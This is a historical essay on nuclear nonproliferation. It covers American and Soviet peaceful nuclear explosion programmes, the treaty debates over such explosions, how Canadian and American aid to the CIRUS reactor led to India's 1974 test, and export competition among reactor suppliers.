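| Main means of control | Peaceful-use pledges and inspection, as well as fuel supply | Dependence on Soviet fuel and expertise; later, IAEA safeguards and the NPT |
| Used fuel | Kept ownership of the fuel it leased in the 1950s, but some exported fuel stayed abroad for decades | Took back power-reactor fuel from Eastern Europe |
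| Help with weapons | Shared designs with Britain from 1958 | Promised China a model bomb and supplied enrichment equipment |

The United States insisted on inspection earlier than the Soviet Union, whose bloc was still opposing it at the IAEA in 1960. But the Soviet Union was more consistent in taking back spent fuel from power reactors, which contained most of the plutonium. Highly enriched research-reactor fuel remained a problem for both countries. Libya, for example, did not return its fresh Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia until 2004.

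The Soviet Union gave China direct help with nuclear weapons, and the United States gave it to Britain, though Britain had tested its own bomb six years before the American agreement. None of the Soviet Union's European allies built a bomb. The Soviet fuel policy made it harder for them to try, but so did the Soviet Union's power over their governments. The United States had no comparable power over most of the countries that bought its reactors.

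## Peaceful nuclear explosions, 1957–1996

In his 1953 speech, Eisenhower proposed giving atomic material to people who would know how to "strip its military casing". A few years later, American weapon designers proposed using nuclear explosives themselves for civilian purposes. A peaceful nuclear explosion is one that a government declares to have a civilian purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas from rock. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran programmes of such explosions. The programmes raised a harder problem than reactors did, because other countries could now claim a right to build nuclear explosives while saying they were not building bombs.

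### Project Plowshare

When the Suez crisis interrupted world trade in 1956, Harold Brown, a physicist at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began to wonder whether nuclear explosives could dig new sea-level canals, according to *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023). Livermore hosted a secret conference on such ideas in February 1957, and the Atomic Energy Commission approved a programme that summer. The programme took the name Plowshare from the biblical verse about beating swords into ploughshares.

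Hydrogen bombs made peaceful nuclear explosions look affordable. They need a small fission explosion to set them off, but most of their energy can come from fusion, which uses relatively cheap fuel and leaves almost no long-lived radioactive by-products. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) reports that designers hoped to cut both the cost and the radioactivity of an explosion about tenfold.

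Edward Teller, Livermore's director and a pioneer of the hydrogen bomb, was the best-known promoter of peaceful nuclear explosions. In October 1958 he sent the Commission a plan that included two harbours in Alaska, a canal across the Alaska Peninsula, a channel through a Pacific reef and extracting oil from tar sands. "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card," he told Alaskans the following year.

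The plan for a harbour at Cape Thompson, in north-west Alaska, advanced furthest. An early version called for five hydrogen explosives with a total yield of 2,400 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). By November 1960 the planned yield had fallen to 280 kilotons. The Inupiat village of Point Hope was 48 kilometres from the site, which the Commission described as far from any human habitation. The villagers knew about the fallout from the Bravo test and organized against the project. Ecologists then confirmed that radioactivity passed from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and on to the people who ate the caribou. The Commission abandoned the harbour in 1962.

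Plowshare carried out 27 tests with 35 explosives between December 1961 and May 1973, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*. More than half tested new explosive designs or ways to place explosives underground. The largest excavation experiment was Sedan, on 6 July 1962. A 104-kiloton explosive buried 194 metres below the Nevada desert blew out a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep.

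Sedan showed that a single explosion could move an enormous amount of earth. But an explosive buried shallowly enough to throw out the rock above it also releases some radioactivity. Livermore used nine tests to develop cleaner explosives for excavation. According to Nordyke, each explosive would release fewer fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion produces.

The main planned use of this technique was to dig a new sea-level canal through Central America. In 1964 Congress authorized $17.5 million to study routes and methods. The study found that fallout might force up to 30,000 people to leave their homes, and in 1970 the commission in charge advised the government not to count on nuclear excavation.

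### Why the American programme ended

By then, Plowshare's most promising use was releasing natural gas from rock too dense for the gas to flow through. A deep explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock, leaving a cavity whose roof collapses into a tall chimney of rubble. Gas seeps into the chimney through new fractures, and a well brings it to the surface.

The first attempt to increase natural gas production with a nuclear explosion was Gasbuggy, a 29-kiloton blast in New Mexico on 10 December 1967, which the US government carried out with the El Paso Natural Gas Company. Gas production rose to six to eight times the previous rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that processors could not filter out, and the company never sold any of it. Two further experiments in Colorado,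 Rulison in 1969 and Rio Blanco in 1973, also produced no saleable gas.

The radiation was probably less of an obstacle than the public's reaction to it. Planners had cut gas users' projected dose to less than 1% of natural background radiation, but few Americans wanted radioactive gas at any dose. In Pennsylvania, 4,600 people signed a petition against a plan to use a 24-kiloton explosion to create a gas store, and the company behind it withdrew in 1968.

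The economics were poor as well. The three gas experiments had cost about $82 million by 1974, and officials estimated that selling all the recoverable gas over 25 years would recoup only 15 to 40% of that. A commercial industry would have needed explosions in hundreds of wells. Companies were also already developing hydraulic fracturing, which breaks the rock with high-pressure fluid.

Test-ban agreements also limited Plowshare. A moratorium stopped all American nuclear tests from late 1958 to September 1961. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 then prohibited any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The Commission argued that only amounts above international safety standards would count as a violation, but fallout was hard to predict. Debris from a 4.3-kiloton cratering test in 1965 rose higher than expected and almost drifted into Canada.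 The government closed down the programme between 1975 and 1977.

### The larger Soviet programme

Soviet officials at first condemned Plowshare. In 1958 their chief delegate at a Geneva conference, Vasiliy Emelyanov, called peaceful explosions a "cover" for continuing to test bombs. The Soviet Union began its own programme in 1965 and carried out 122 explosions by 1988, not counting tests of new designs. Nordyke counts 12 for the United States on the same basis.

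Geologists used 39 of the Soviet explosions to send shock waves through the Earth's crust and map its structure from the echoes, and the gas industry used 25 to hollow out storage caverns in underground salt. Together, these made up more than half of the Soviet total.

The first Soviet peaceful explosion, Chagan, was meant to create a reservoir in the dry steppe of Kazakhstan. On 15 January 1965, engineers set off a 140-kiloton explosive beneath a river bed that was dry for much of the year. The crater was almost the same size as Sedan's, and the spring melt filled it with 6.4 million cubic metres of water. Farmers were still using the water for cattle in the 1990s. About 20% of the radioactivity escaped, and American and Japanese monitors detected it over Japan.

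The most impressive success was at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, where a gas well had been burning out of control for almost three years. It was losing 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a large city. Engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, at a depth of around 1,500 metres, and exploded a 30-kiloton device there in September 1966. The shock squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. They sealed three more wells this way but failed to seal a fifth in 1981.

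Excavation worked less well. Planners wanted to use several hundred explosives to dig part of a canal that would send water from northern Russia to the shrinking Caspian Sea. In a 1971 trial, they set off a row of three 15-kiloton explosives in wet, loose ground. The sides slumped and left a trench 700 metres long but only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout.

The Soviet record is stronger evidence than the American one that nuclear explosions can do useful work. It is harder to judge whether they were worthwhile. Engineers used two explosions to increase production at one oil field, but refineries near Perm refused the oil because of its radioactivity. The programme ended in 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing.

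### Can a civilian explosive be separated from a bomb?

Governments argued over peaceful nuclear explosions most directly between 1965 and 1967, when Latin American countries were negotiating a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Brazil and Argentina wanted to keep the right to carry out such explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union objected, although the American and Soviet governments were running their own peaceful explosion programmes.

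A nuclear explosive works the same way whatever its purpose. The Atomic Energy Commission classified the whole Plowshare programme as secret at the outset because the designs were too close to those of weapons. Civilian explosives later became more specialized. Livermore built one for gas wells that was less than 20 centimetres across and produced very little tritium. But these changes reduced contamination but not the force of the blast, and they required more skill than building a simple bomb.

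A country able to make a peaceful nuclear explosive has shown that it can make a bomb. According to Serrano's *Common Security in Latin America*, American and British officials argued that such a country would have a military capability immediately if it also had some means of delivery. "Immediately" was an exaggeration, since a device built for a mine shaft may be too heavy or fragile for an aircraft. The Brazilian delegate, Sérgio Correa da Costa, compared nuclear explosives with radio, which also has military uses. The comparison understates the military value of a nuclear explosive, because a country with a working one already has the fissile material and a proven design, which are the hardest parts of a bomb to obtain.

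Argentina replied that a device becomes a weapon only if its owner intends to use it as one. Inspectors could watch a civilian explosion and measure its yield, but they could not observe what the government intended to do with its next device, and a later government might have different intentions.

Soviet explosions show how hard it is to tell what a nuclear explosion was for, even afterwards. American officials took Chagan for a weapons test that accidentally leaked radioactive material. The Soviet Union described three explosions near the Caspian Sea in 1969 and 1970 as experiments in making reservoirs, but nobody is known to have used the craters. Russian newspapers later reported that the real aim was to find a new site for testing very large weapons. Nordyke could not confirm this but thought it fitted the history of Soviet testing.

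These arguments are strong reasons not to let more countries build nuclear explosives for any purpose, but those countries would not necessarily have had to give up the benefits. William Epstein, the United Nations official who advised the negotiators, suggested an international service as one alternative to a complete ban. A country that already had nuclear weapons could bring an explosive to the site, guard it, set it off and leave. The customer would get a harbour or a gas well without possessing the device or learning how to make one.

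### Article V of the NPT

The NPT adopted this solution in 1968. Article II extended the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons to "other nuclear explosive devices". In return, Article V promised countries without nuclear weapons the potential benefits of peaceful explosions without discrimination and under international observation. Suppliers were to charge as little as possible for the explosives and nothing for research and development. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) describes two ways to supply the explosions, through an international body or by direct agreement between governments.

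The service was soundly designed to prevent proliferation, but it left the nuclear-weapon states' monopoly in place. A customer would depend on one of those states for permission, price and timing, and the supplier might learn something useful for its own weapons from every explosion. The service was also incompatible with a complete ban on nuclear testing, which many potential customers wanted too.

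No country ever received an explosion under Article V. The technology had not proved commercially viable even in the United States, so there was little to share. The service was therefore never tested with countries that wanted the explosions, though it clearly did not satisfy those that wanted to be able to produce their own.

### A legal position for India, Brazil and Argentina

The Latin American treaty, opened for signature in February 1967 at Tlatelolco in Mexico City, left more room for a national programme than the NPT did. Article 18 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967) allows members to carry out peaceful explosions, even with "devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons". But they must comply with the rest of the treaty, including Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way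 and has characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes".

Mexico and the United States concluded that the Treaty of Tlatelolco barred members from using any nuclear explosive that would also work as a weapon. Since nobody knew how to make one that would not, no member could yet carry out a peaceful explosion under this reading. Argentina and Brazil read Article 18 literally, as permitting peaceful nuclear explosions. The Mexican negotiators accepted the ambiguity because they needed both countries in the treaty, and Serrano suggests they expected outside pressure to stop members from using the right.

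Brazil took advantage of the compromise by ratifying the treaty without waiving the conditions for its entry into force, which included ratification by every country in the region. The treaty therefore did not bind Brazil, but Brazilian diplomats could cite it as proof of good faith when they refused to join the NPT. Argentina signed the treaty but did not ratify it. Its delegate complained in 1968 that the NPT would "disarm the unarmed" while leaving the superpowers free to continue their arms race.

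In *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, Wrobel calls the right to peaceful explosions "a question of principle" for Brazil, but also says that the country wanted to keep "the nuclear path" open. The two motives were compatible, because a government could train specialists and seek enrichment and reprocessing plants while truthfully saying that it had not decided to build a weapon.

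Like Brazil and Argentina, India stayed outside the NPT and claimed the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions. It described its 1974 nuclear explosion as peaceful. Brazil and Argentina never set off a nuclear explosion. After both had returned to civilian rule, they gave up their claim to that right in 1990 and accepted full IAEA safeguards in 1991. Both were fully bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco by 1994.

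### From the 1976 treaty to a complete ban

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but either could have evaded the limit by calling a larger test peaceful. A companion treaty in 1976 therefore applied the same limit to every individual peaceful explosion.

Soviet negotiators insisted on an exception for groups of explosions, citing the Caspian canal. The treaty allowed a group a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, but if the total exceeded 150 kilotons, observers from the other country had to be able to measure each explosion on site. The Soviet government had abandoned nuclear excavation for the canal by the mid-1980s, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, when both countries' programmes were over.

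The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty went further. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) follows the negotiations in Geneva from January 1994 to September 1996. China insisted on an exemption for peaceful explosions almost to the end. It had no programme like the Soviet one, but argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals should not permanently give up a potentially useful technology. Other delegations feared that an exemption would let countries keep testing weapons by calling the tests peaceful.

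In June 1996 China accepted a compromise on peaceful explosions in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, but a conference ten years after its entry into force can consider allowing peaceful ones if any member asks. Every member at the conference would have to agree before work on an amendment could start, and the amendment would have to rule out any military benefit. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States, China and India are among those that have not.

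## India: from a research reactor to the 1974 test

By the mid-1960s India had plutonium and a legal argument for peaceful explosions. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada supplied as development aid. The United States sold India the heavy water for the reactor, and an American company designed the plant that extracted the plutonium. India promised both governments that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither government secured a right to independent inspection.

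### Bhabha's plan

The physicist Homi Bhabha began looking for money for nuclear research in March 1944, three years before India became independent. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru later made Bhabha the first chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission and, in 1954, head of a new Department of Atomic Energy. Bhabha answered only to Nehru.

Bhabha planned to develop nuclear power in three stages. The first reactors would run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The plutonium would fuel breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they use. In the last stage, reactors would run on thorium, which is abundant in India. The plan gave India a civilian reason to separate plutonium long before it had a power station.

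In *The Buddha Smiles*, Wohlstetter (1978) found no persuasive economic case for separating plutonium so early, since an Indian breeder reactor was still a distant prospect in the 1970s. But American and British planners had held equally vague hopes for plutonium in the 1940s and 1950s, so the weak economic case does not prove that India's purpose was military.

*Nuclear Programs and Policies* argues that Nehru and Bhabha deliberately built a weapons option into the programme from the start. When a member of the Constituent Assembly asked in 1948 why all nuclear research, not just military work, had to be secret, Nehru replied that he did not know how to distinguish the two. He also said that no "pious sentiments" would stop India from using atomic energy for other purposes if it were compelled to. Nehru understood the military potential and wanted to keep it, but these remarks do not amount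 to a plan to build a bomb. The nuclear physicist Iyengar (2009), in *Briefings on Nuclear Technology*, maintained that India had not worked towards a bomb, and that the facilities built to prepare for nuclear power "automatically" made it capable of building one.

### The reactor, the heavy water and the fuel

India's first reactor, a 1-megawatt pool design called Apsara, was built from British drawings and started in August 1956 on imported enriched fuel. It was far too small to make much plutonium. For a larger reactor, Bhabha preferred natural uranium because India could mine it, whereas enriched uranium would have had to be imported and accepted with foreign inspections.

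Canada offered India a copy of NRX, a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor it had been running at Chalk River, Ontario, since 1947. The two governments signed an agreement on 28 April 1956. According to Nonproarchive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada agreed to pay the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing the reactor, to provide experts and to train Indian staff. India provided the site, labour and local materials. Dianuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), which reprints a 1996 report by the anti-nuclear campaigner David Martin, puts the total cost at about $17 million. Canada paid $9.5 million of this, or 56%, through the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development programme.

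India agreed to ensure that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" would serve "peaceful purposes only", as quoted by Abraham and Ramana, two critics of the Indian programme. "Products" covered plutonium. But Canada obtained no right to inspect, and the two governments did not define "peaceful".

The reactor also needed heavy water, which India could not yet make. India had rejected the inspections that came with a standard 123 agreement, so the US Atomic Energy Commission sold it the heavy water under a separate contract, signed on 16 March 1956. Sources give the amount as 19 or 21 tons, depending on whether they use metric tons or short tons (2,000 pounds). Commission minutes in the ICAAD collection record the sale of 11 short tons in addition to 10 already approved. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) cites American export records for the equivalent figure of 19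 metric tons. At $28 a pound, the whole supply would have cost about $1.2 million.

India agreed to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Unlike the Canadian agreement, the clause did not mention the reactor's products, although American officials later maintained that it covered the plutonium too. It also did not provide for inspection. The reactor became known as CIRUS, whose last two letters stand for the United States.

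The 1956 agreement left open whether Canada or India would supply the fuel. The choice mattered because a supplier could inspect its fuel and stop sending it if the owner misused the reactor. Bhabha wanted to use Indian fuel. Canada put the settlement in a letter to Nehru on 6 February 1960. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records what Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat, told American officials about it in confidence.

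Canada would provide up to 100 fuel elements, and India would give special consideration to using its own. India would keep the records and do its own yearly check of the fuel. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but only of plutonium from Canadian fuel. The letter acknowledged that nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor. India could instead offer to sell Canada an amount of plutonium equal to what the Canadian fuel had produced. As India replaced the Canadian elements with its own, the audit would cover less and less of the reactor's plutonium.

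The American official told Williamson that Canada had no safeguards at all. Williamson agreed, off the record, that the terms were poor. Atomic Energy of Canada, the state-owned reactor company, had negotiated them with Bhabha before the foreign ministry knew. Canada also feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone with Indian fuel, and that a breakdown would damage Canadian prestige. The American replied that the United States tried to add missing safeguards whenever it negotiated a later contract. But the United States' own heavy-water contract gave it no right to inspect CIRUS.

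CIRUS started in July 1960.

### The reprocessing plant at Trombay

Nehru approved a reprocessing plant called Phoenix in July 1958. India began building it in April 1961 at Trombay, the research centre near Bombay where CIRUS stood. The plant used the Purex process, which the United States had developed and then declassified. American chemists had described this kind of solvent extraction at Geneva in 1955.

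India also bought engineering designs. In 1959 Bhabha signed a contract with Vitro International, an arm of the American company that had designed the Purex plant at Hanford. The company's predecessor had worked on the wartime bomb project. The sale was legal and caused little concern at the time.

At the opening of Phoenix, Bhabha said that Indian scientists and engineers had designed and built the plant entirely by themselves. Paul Leventhal, who investigated the matter for a US Senate committee, said that a secret consortium of American and European companies had supplied it, but he does not name them in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (2005). The Vitro contract contradicts Bhabha's claim about the design, but Indian engineers did build the plant and adapt it to local conditions. Because India had built Phoenix itself, no supplier had a right to inspect it.

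Canadian and American laboratories also trained Indian scientists and engineers. Wohlstetter counts this training as part of the outside help that made an Indian bomb quicker to build. The table shows that the suppliers had little control over any of this help.

| Part of the programme | Source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CIRUS reactor | Canada, largely as aid | Peaceful purposes only; no independent inspection |
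| Heavy water | United States | Peaceful purposes only; no inspection |
| Natural-uranium fuel | Canada and India | Indian self-inspection and an optional joint audit of plutonium from Canadian fuel |
| Reprocessing plant | Indian construction, American design and chemistry | No inspection |

### How much plutonium CIRUS could make

CIRUS would make roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, after subtracting the plutonium that fissions in the core. This is slightly less than the one-gram rule of thumb for natural-uranium reactors. Running at 50% of its 40-megawatt capacity for a year, CIRUS would produce 40 × 365 × 0.5 = 7,300 megawatt-days of heat and about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium. At 80%, it would produce 11,680 megawatt-days and about 10.5 kilograms.

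The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so CIRUS could make one in nine to fifteen months. Canadian and American officials expected the reactor to make about 10 kilograms a year when they supplied it, according to *Nuclear Programs and Policies*.

The true figure is uncertain because India has kept the operating records secret. *Inaccessible archive* (2022) describes decades of trying to estimate the stockpile without knowing how often the reactor shut down. In January 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau thought India could produce 20 to 30 weapons. In 1986 *Foreign Policy* estimated that all the plutonium India had accumulated by then was enough for only 5 to 10.

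India used about 22 kilograms of its plutonium to fuel a small test reactor called Purnima, and up to 8 kilograms in the 1974 device. Together, by the calculation above, these amounts were three to four and a half years' output from CIRUS.

### From China's test to the American warning

Bhabha began advertising India's ability to build a bomb before the country had the material. In February 1961 he said India could build one in about two years. On 4 October 1964, twelve days before China's first test, he said it could do so within 18 months of a decision. *The Road to Pokharan*, Sondhi's review of George Perkovich's 1999 history *India's Nuclear Bomb*, points out that India had no separated plutonium until the Trombay plant began operating in 1964.

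China had defeated India in a border war in 1962, and the Chinese nuclear test strengthened the case for an Indian bomb. Bhabha pressed Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, to start work on nuclear explosives. In November 1964 Shastri told parliament that nuclear devices could dig tunnels and clear mountains. Wohlstetter concludes from public evidence that Shastri also allowed work that would shorten the time India needed to make a nuclear device, while leaving open whether India would make one.

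American officials did not consistently oppose an Indian bomb. In 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed helping India test a device before China did, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that on three occasions from China's test up to 1966, American officials considered giving India nuclear weapons as a counterweight.

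In April 1968 Canada's envoy gave Prime Minister Indira Gandhi a note urging India to join the NPT and so give up the option of building nuclear weapons. According to the US Embassy in New Delhi, she replied that she saw no advantage for India in signing and did not regard the treaty as a step towards peace (*NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence*, 1968).

Two months later, Canadian inspectors visiting CIRUS found that India had irradiated some fuel only lightly. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that the irradiation was low enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into isotopes that weapon designers try to avoid. The Canadians estimated that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. This was evidence that India could supply a weapons programme,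 but it did not show that the government had decided to have one.

On 16 November 1970 American diplomats gave India's Atomic Energy Commission an aide-memoire, a formal written statement of the US position. It appears in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, a briefing for senior officials by the assistant secretary of state, Sisco (1972). The aide-memoire stated that developing a peaceful nuclear explosive was "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons", because nobody could distinguish the two technologies. The United States would therefore not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as a peaceful use.

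India did not accept this interpretation. Its representatives had argued that using an explosive to build a canal or reservoir would keep the promise. The American note made the disagreement explicit but did not change the contract, and the United States and Canada continued aid without requiring India to accept the interpretation publicly. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned Indira Gandhi that India should not use Canadian plutonium for any nuclear device.

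Sisco's briefing shows how little leverage Washington thought it had. The main nuclear penalty would be to stop supplying enriched uranium for the American-built power station at Tarapur, but India might then refuse to pay the $88 million it owed for the plant and its first fuel. A mild response would encourage other countries to follow India, while a severe one could end American influence over India's next steps. Sisco also dismissed offering India a peaceful nuclear explosion service, like the one promised in Article V of the NPT, because India would almost certainly refuse.

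### Why the test came as a surprise

American intelligence received a series of reports in late 1971 and early 1972 that India was about to test. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* reproduces many of the documents that followed. In January 1972 the State Department's analysts warned that India could probably hide its preparations, because the United States was making only a modest effort to find them. In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, said that India had decided to test and would use the Thar Desert. American officials discounted this because it was not his ministry's official view.

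In August 1972 US intelligence agencies put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". A State Department (1972) study the next month found that India could test at short notice and run a rudimentary weapons programme for $10 million to $20 million a year. The study went to Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser.

Perkovich, whom Burr quotes, believes that support for developing a device had solidified by late 1971, that concentrated work on its components began in spring 1972, and that Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. These dates are partly conjecture. Raja Ramanna, a leader of the project, later said that the planners had avoided writing down their decisions because they wanted to prevent leaks. In January 1974 the American embassy thought an early test less likely than in previous years, mainly because of India's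 economic problems.

India exploded the device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, at 8:05 a.m. on 18 May 1974. All India Radio announced a successful explosion "for peaceful purposes". Dianuke gives the yield as 12 kilotons, while the online article *How India Got the Nuclear Bomb* reports more recent estimates of 4 to 6 kilotons.

The intelligence agencies completed a post-mortem in July. They found that reporting on the subject had declined during the 20 months before the test, with "no sense of urgency", and that each agency had assumed another was looking for firm evidence. By their own reasoning, the 1972 estimate should have been 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. They found that nobody had asked the photographic analysts to examine satellite images that the agencies had specifically requested.

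Wohlstetter places more of the blame on policy. U.S. officials had not decided what they would do about an Indian explosion, so intelligence agencies had little reason to keep looking for one. Better intelligence would have given officials more time to object, but they had already objected in 1970.

### Whose heavy water?

After the test, American officials tried to distance the United States from it. Secretary of State Kissinger told the press that the material had come from a Canadian reactor without adequate safeguards, according to Artistes pour la Paix's *Canada’s plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*. Leventhal recalled that a US Atomic Energy Commission official telephoned him to say that the United States had had "absolutely nothing to do with it".

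The Senate committee learned of the heavy-water sale in 1976. The State Department then told the committee that the American water had leaked out at 10% a year and was gone by the time India made the plutonium. Canada reported a loss rate below 1%.

Even at the State Department's replacement rate of 10% a year, 35% of the original American water would have remained after ten years. At a loss of 1% a year, 90% would have remained. *Foreign Policy* gives the reactor's expected loss by design as only 0.3% a year, which would have left 97%. The plutonium in the device was therefore almost certainly made with mostly American heavy water.

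The State Department had recognized the connection earlier, though the official who called Leventhal may not have known this. Sisco's 1972 briefing identified CIRUS as the probable source of plutonium for any Indian test and set out the American claim over it. On the day of the explosion, David Schneider, the embassy's second-ranking official, described the heavy-water sale and the 1970 warning in a cable. If India had used CIRUS plutonium, Schneider wrote in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), "we have a problem".

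Schneider did not accuse India of lying; Indian officials had said only that they were studying peaceful explosions. The cable also cites a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and explain it as scrap or processing losses. If the regulator was right, ordinary accounting might not have detected the diversion either.

Canada responded more strongly than the United States. On 22 May 1974 it suspended nuclear shipments and cooperation, including work on a second power reactor in Rajasthan, which did not start until 1981. In December it adopted a policy requiring customers to promise not to use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive, peaceful or otherwise. For two years after the test, Canada tried to get India to accept stricter terms, but India would accept safeguards only on the two Rajasthan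 power reactors. Canada ended cooperation on the second anniversary of the test. In December 1976, it restricted nuclear trade to countries that had joined the NPT.

### What India could have done alone

India could probably have made the heavy water for CIRUS itself a few years later. Its first plant opened in 1962, and *Foreign Policy* cites a report that the plant produced 10 to 12 metric tons a year. At that rate, India would have needed about two years to make the 19 tons for a reactor like CIRUS, so it could have filled one in 1964 instead of 1960.

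Building the reactor would have been harder. Wohlstetter cites a 1976 estimate by the engineer John Lamarsh that a small or developing country could build a simple graphite reactor in four or five years. It would run on natural uranium, need no heavy water and make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. If India had started one after China's test in October 1964, it could have finished by 1969 and still tested in the early or mid-1970s.

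India's own projects took much longer. Its first two power reactors at Madras, which it built after working with Canada on the Rajasthan design, took 17 and 15 years from order to operation. The 100-megawatt Dhruva research reactor, the successor to CIRUS, started only in 1985. Power reactors are more complicated than a simple reactor for producing plutonium, and India had less reason to hurry with Dhruva while CIRUS was working. Still, a reactor that took 15 years from 1964 would have started in 1979 and produced enough plutonium for a first bomb a year or two later. India would also have needed to develop reprocessing without American designs. A delay of several years therefore seems more likely than none, though the comparison cannot give an exact figure.

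Wohlstetter thinks this kind of calculation misses a more important effect, which is that civilian aid can bring undecided governments close to a bomb while they postpone the decision. A government already determined to get a bomb may build the necessary plants without help, but most governments have not decided. By the time Shastri considered nuclear explosives, India had a reactor and a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium. Without them, he would have had to approve an expensive new reactor whose military purpose would have been much harder to disguise.

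According to Sondhi's summary, Perkovich argues that India's nuclear scientists drove the weapons programme more than the armed forces or any immediate threat did. The scientists had not delivered the cheap power they had promised, and a weapons option helped justify their budgets. If so, Canada and the United States also aided the weapons programme indirectly, by helping to build up the nuclear establishment that was the main lobby for a bomb. Sondhi thinks Perkovich gives too little weight to the 1962 defeat and India's fear of China, which would have created pressure for a bomb even with a weaker nuclear establishment.

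The programme's slow pace supports Wohlstetter's argument. India waited almost ten years after China's test to explode a device, and according to Burr it did not decide to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. A government moving this slowly might well have delayed a bomb much longer if it had first needed to build a reactor for the purpose.

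## Competition among suppliers in the 1960s and 1970s

Canada accepted weak terms for CIRUS partly because it feared that India would finish the reactor without Canadian help. More suppliers faced this kind of pressure once buyers could choose among several sellers. American companies' share of reactor export orders fell from 85% through 1972 to 42% over the next three years, according to industry figures in GAO's *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977).

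### How American companies lost their lead

The American lead was fairly new. Time magazine reported in the 1960s that Western Europe had 29 nuclear power installations and the United States 12. British, French, German and Swedish manufacturers were competing with General Electric and Westinghouse for European orders worth $500 million a year. Britain and France offered gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators, and Canada offered the CANDU, a heavy-water power reactor, none of which needed American enriched fuel.

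General Electric and Westinghouse offered turnkey contracts, under which one company builds a power station for a fixed price and hands it over ready to run. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a 515-megawatt station at Oyster Creek for $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. The low prices helped persuade utilities in the United States and abroad to choose American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and slightly enriched uranium. India bought its Tarapur station from General Electric on turnkey terms.

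American companies also licensed their designs to foreign manufacturers, some of which became competitors. The French company Framatome learned to build light-water reactors under an American licence. Siemens, a West German licensee of Westinghouse, merged its reactor business with that of AEG, another German company, to form Kraftwerk Union (KWU). Westinghouse suspended Siemens's licence in 1970, but by then the Germans could build the reactors themselves.

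West Germany sold its first power reactor abroad in 1968, to Argentina, and had sold about ten by 1977. France sold a light-water reactor to Belgium in 1969. Canada sold CANDU reactors to India, Pakistan, Argentina and South Korea. Britain sold one gas-cooled power station each to Italy and Japan in the 1950s, but later had more success selling enrichment and reprocessing services.

The new exporters had built more factory capacity than their home markets could use. KWU lost 47 million marks in 1975. Industry sources told American diplomats that it needed eight orders a year, four of them from abroad, to use its full capacity. The export market then shrank. CIA's *The Nuclear Reactor Industry* (1983) reports an average of 13 reactor exports a year in the early 1970s, but only 16 in total in the five years to 1982.

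Governments helped their companies with cheap credit. The president of the US Export-Import Bank said the bank was probably the nuclear industry's "best friend in the U.S. government". Multinational Monitor (1980) reports that reactor sales accounted for 13 to 30% of the bank's direct lending over four years. When Framatome won a South Korean order in 1980, French banks lent the buyer $1.25 billion at 7.5% interest, with no payments for eight years.

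### The closed order book for enriched uranium

Buyers of light-water reactors depended on the United States for enriched uranium, which gave Washington a way to enforce its conditions. In 1974 the US government stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts because it had already committed its plants' capacity. The decision came less than a year after the Arab oil embargo, when importing countries were especially worried about relying on one supplier of energy.

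European countries were already building alternatives to American enrichment. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands had formed Urenco to enrich uranium with centrifuges. France was leading Eurodif, a gaseous diffusion project with Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran. Its plant was designed to supply about 90 large reactors. GAO later called American reliance on enrichment as a non-proliferation tool "outdated and unrealistic".

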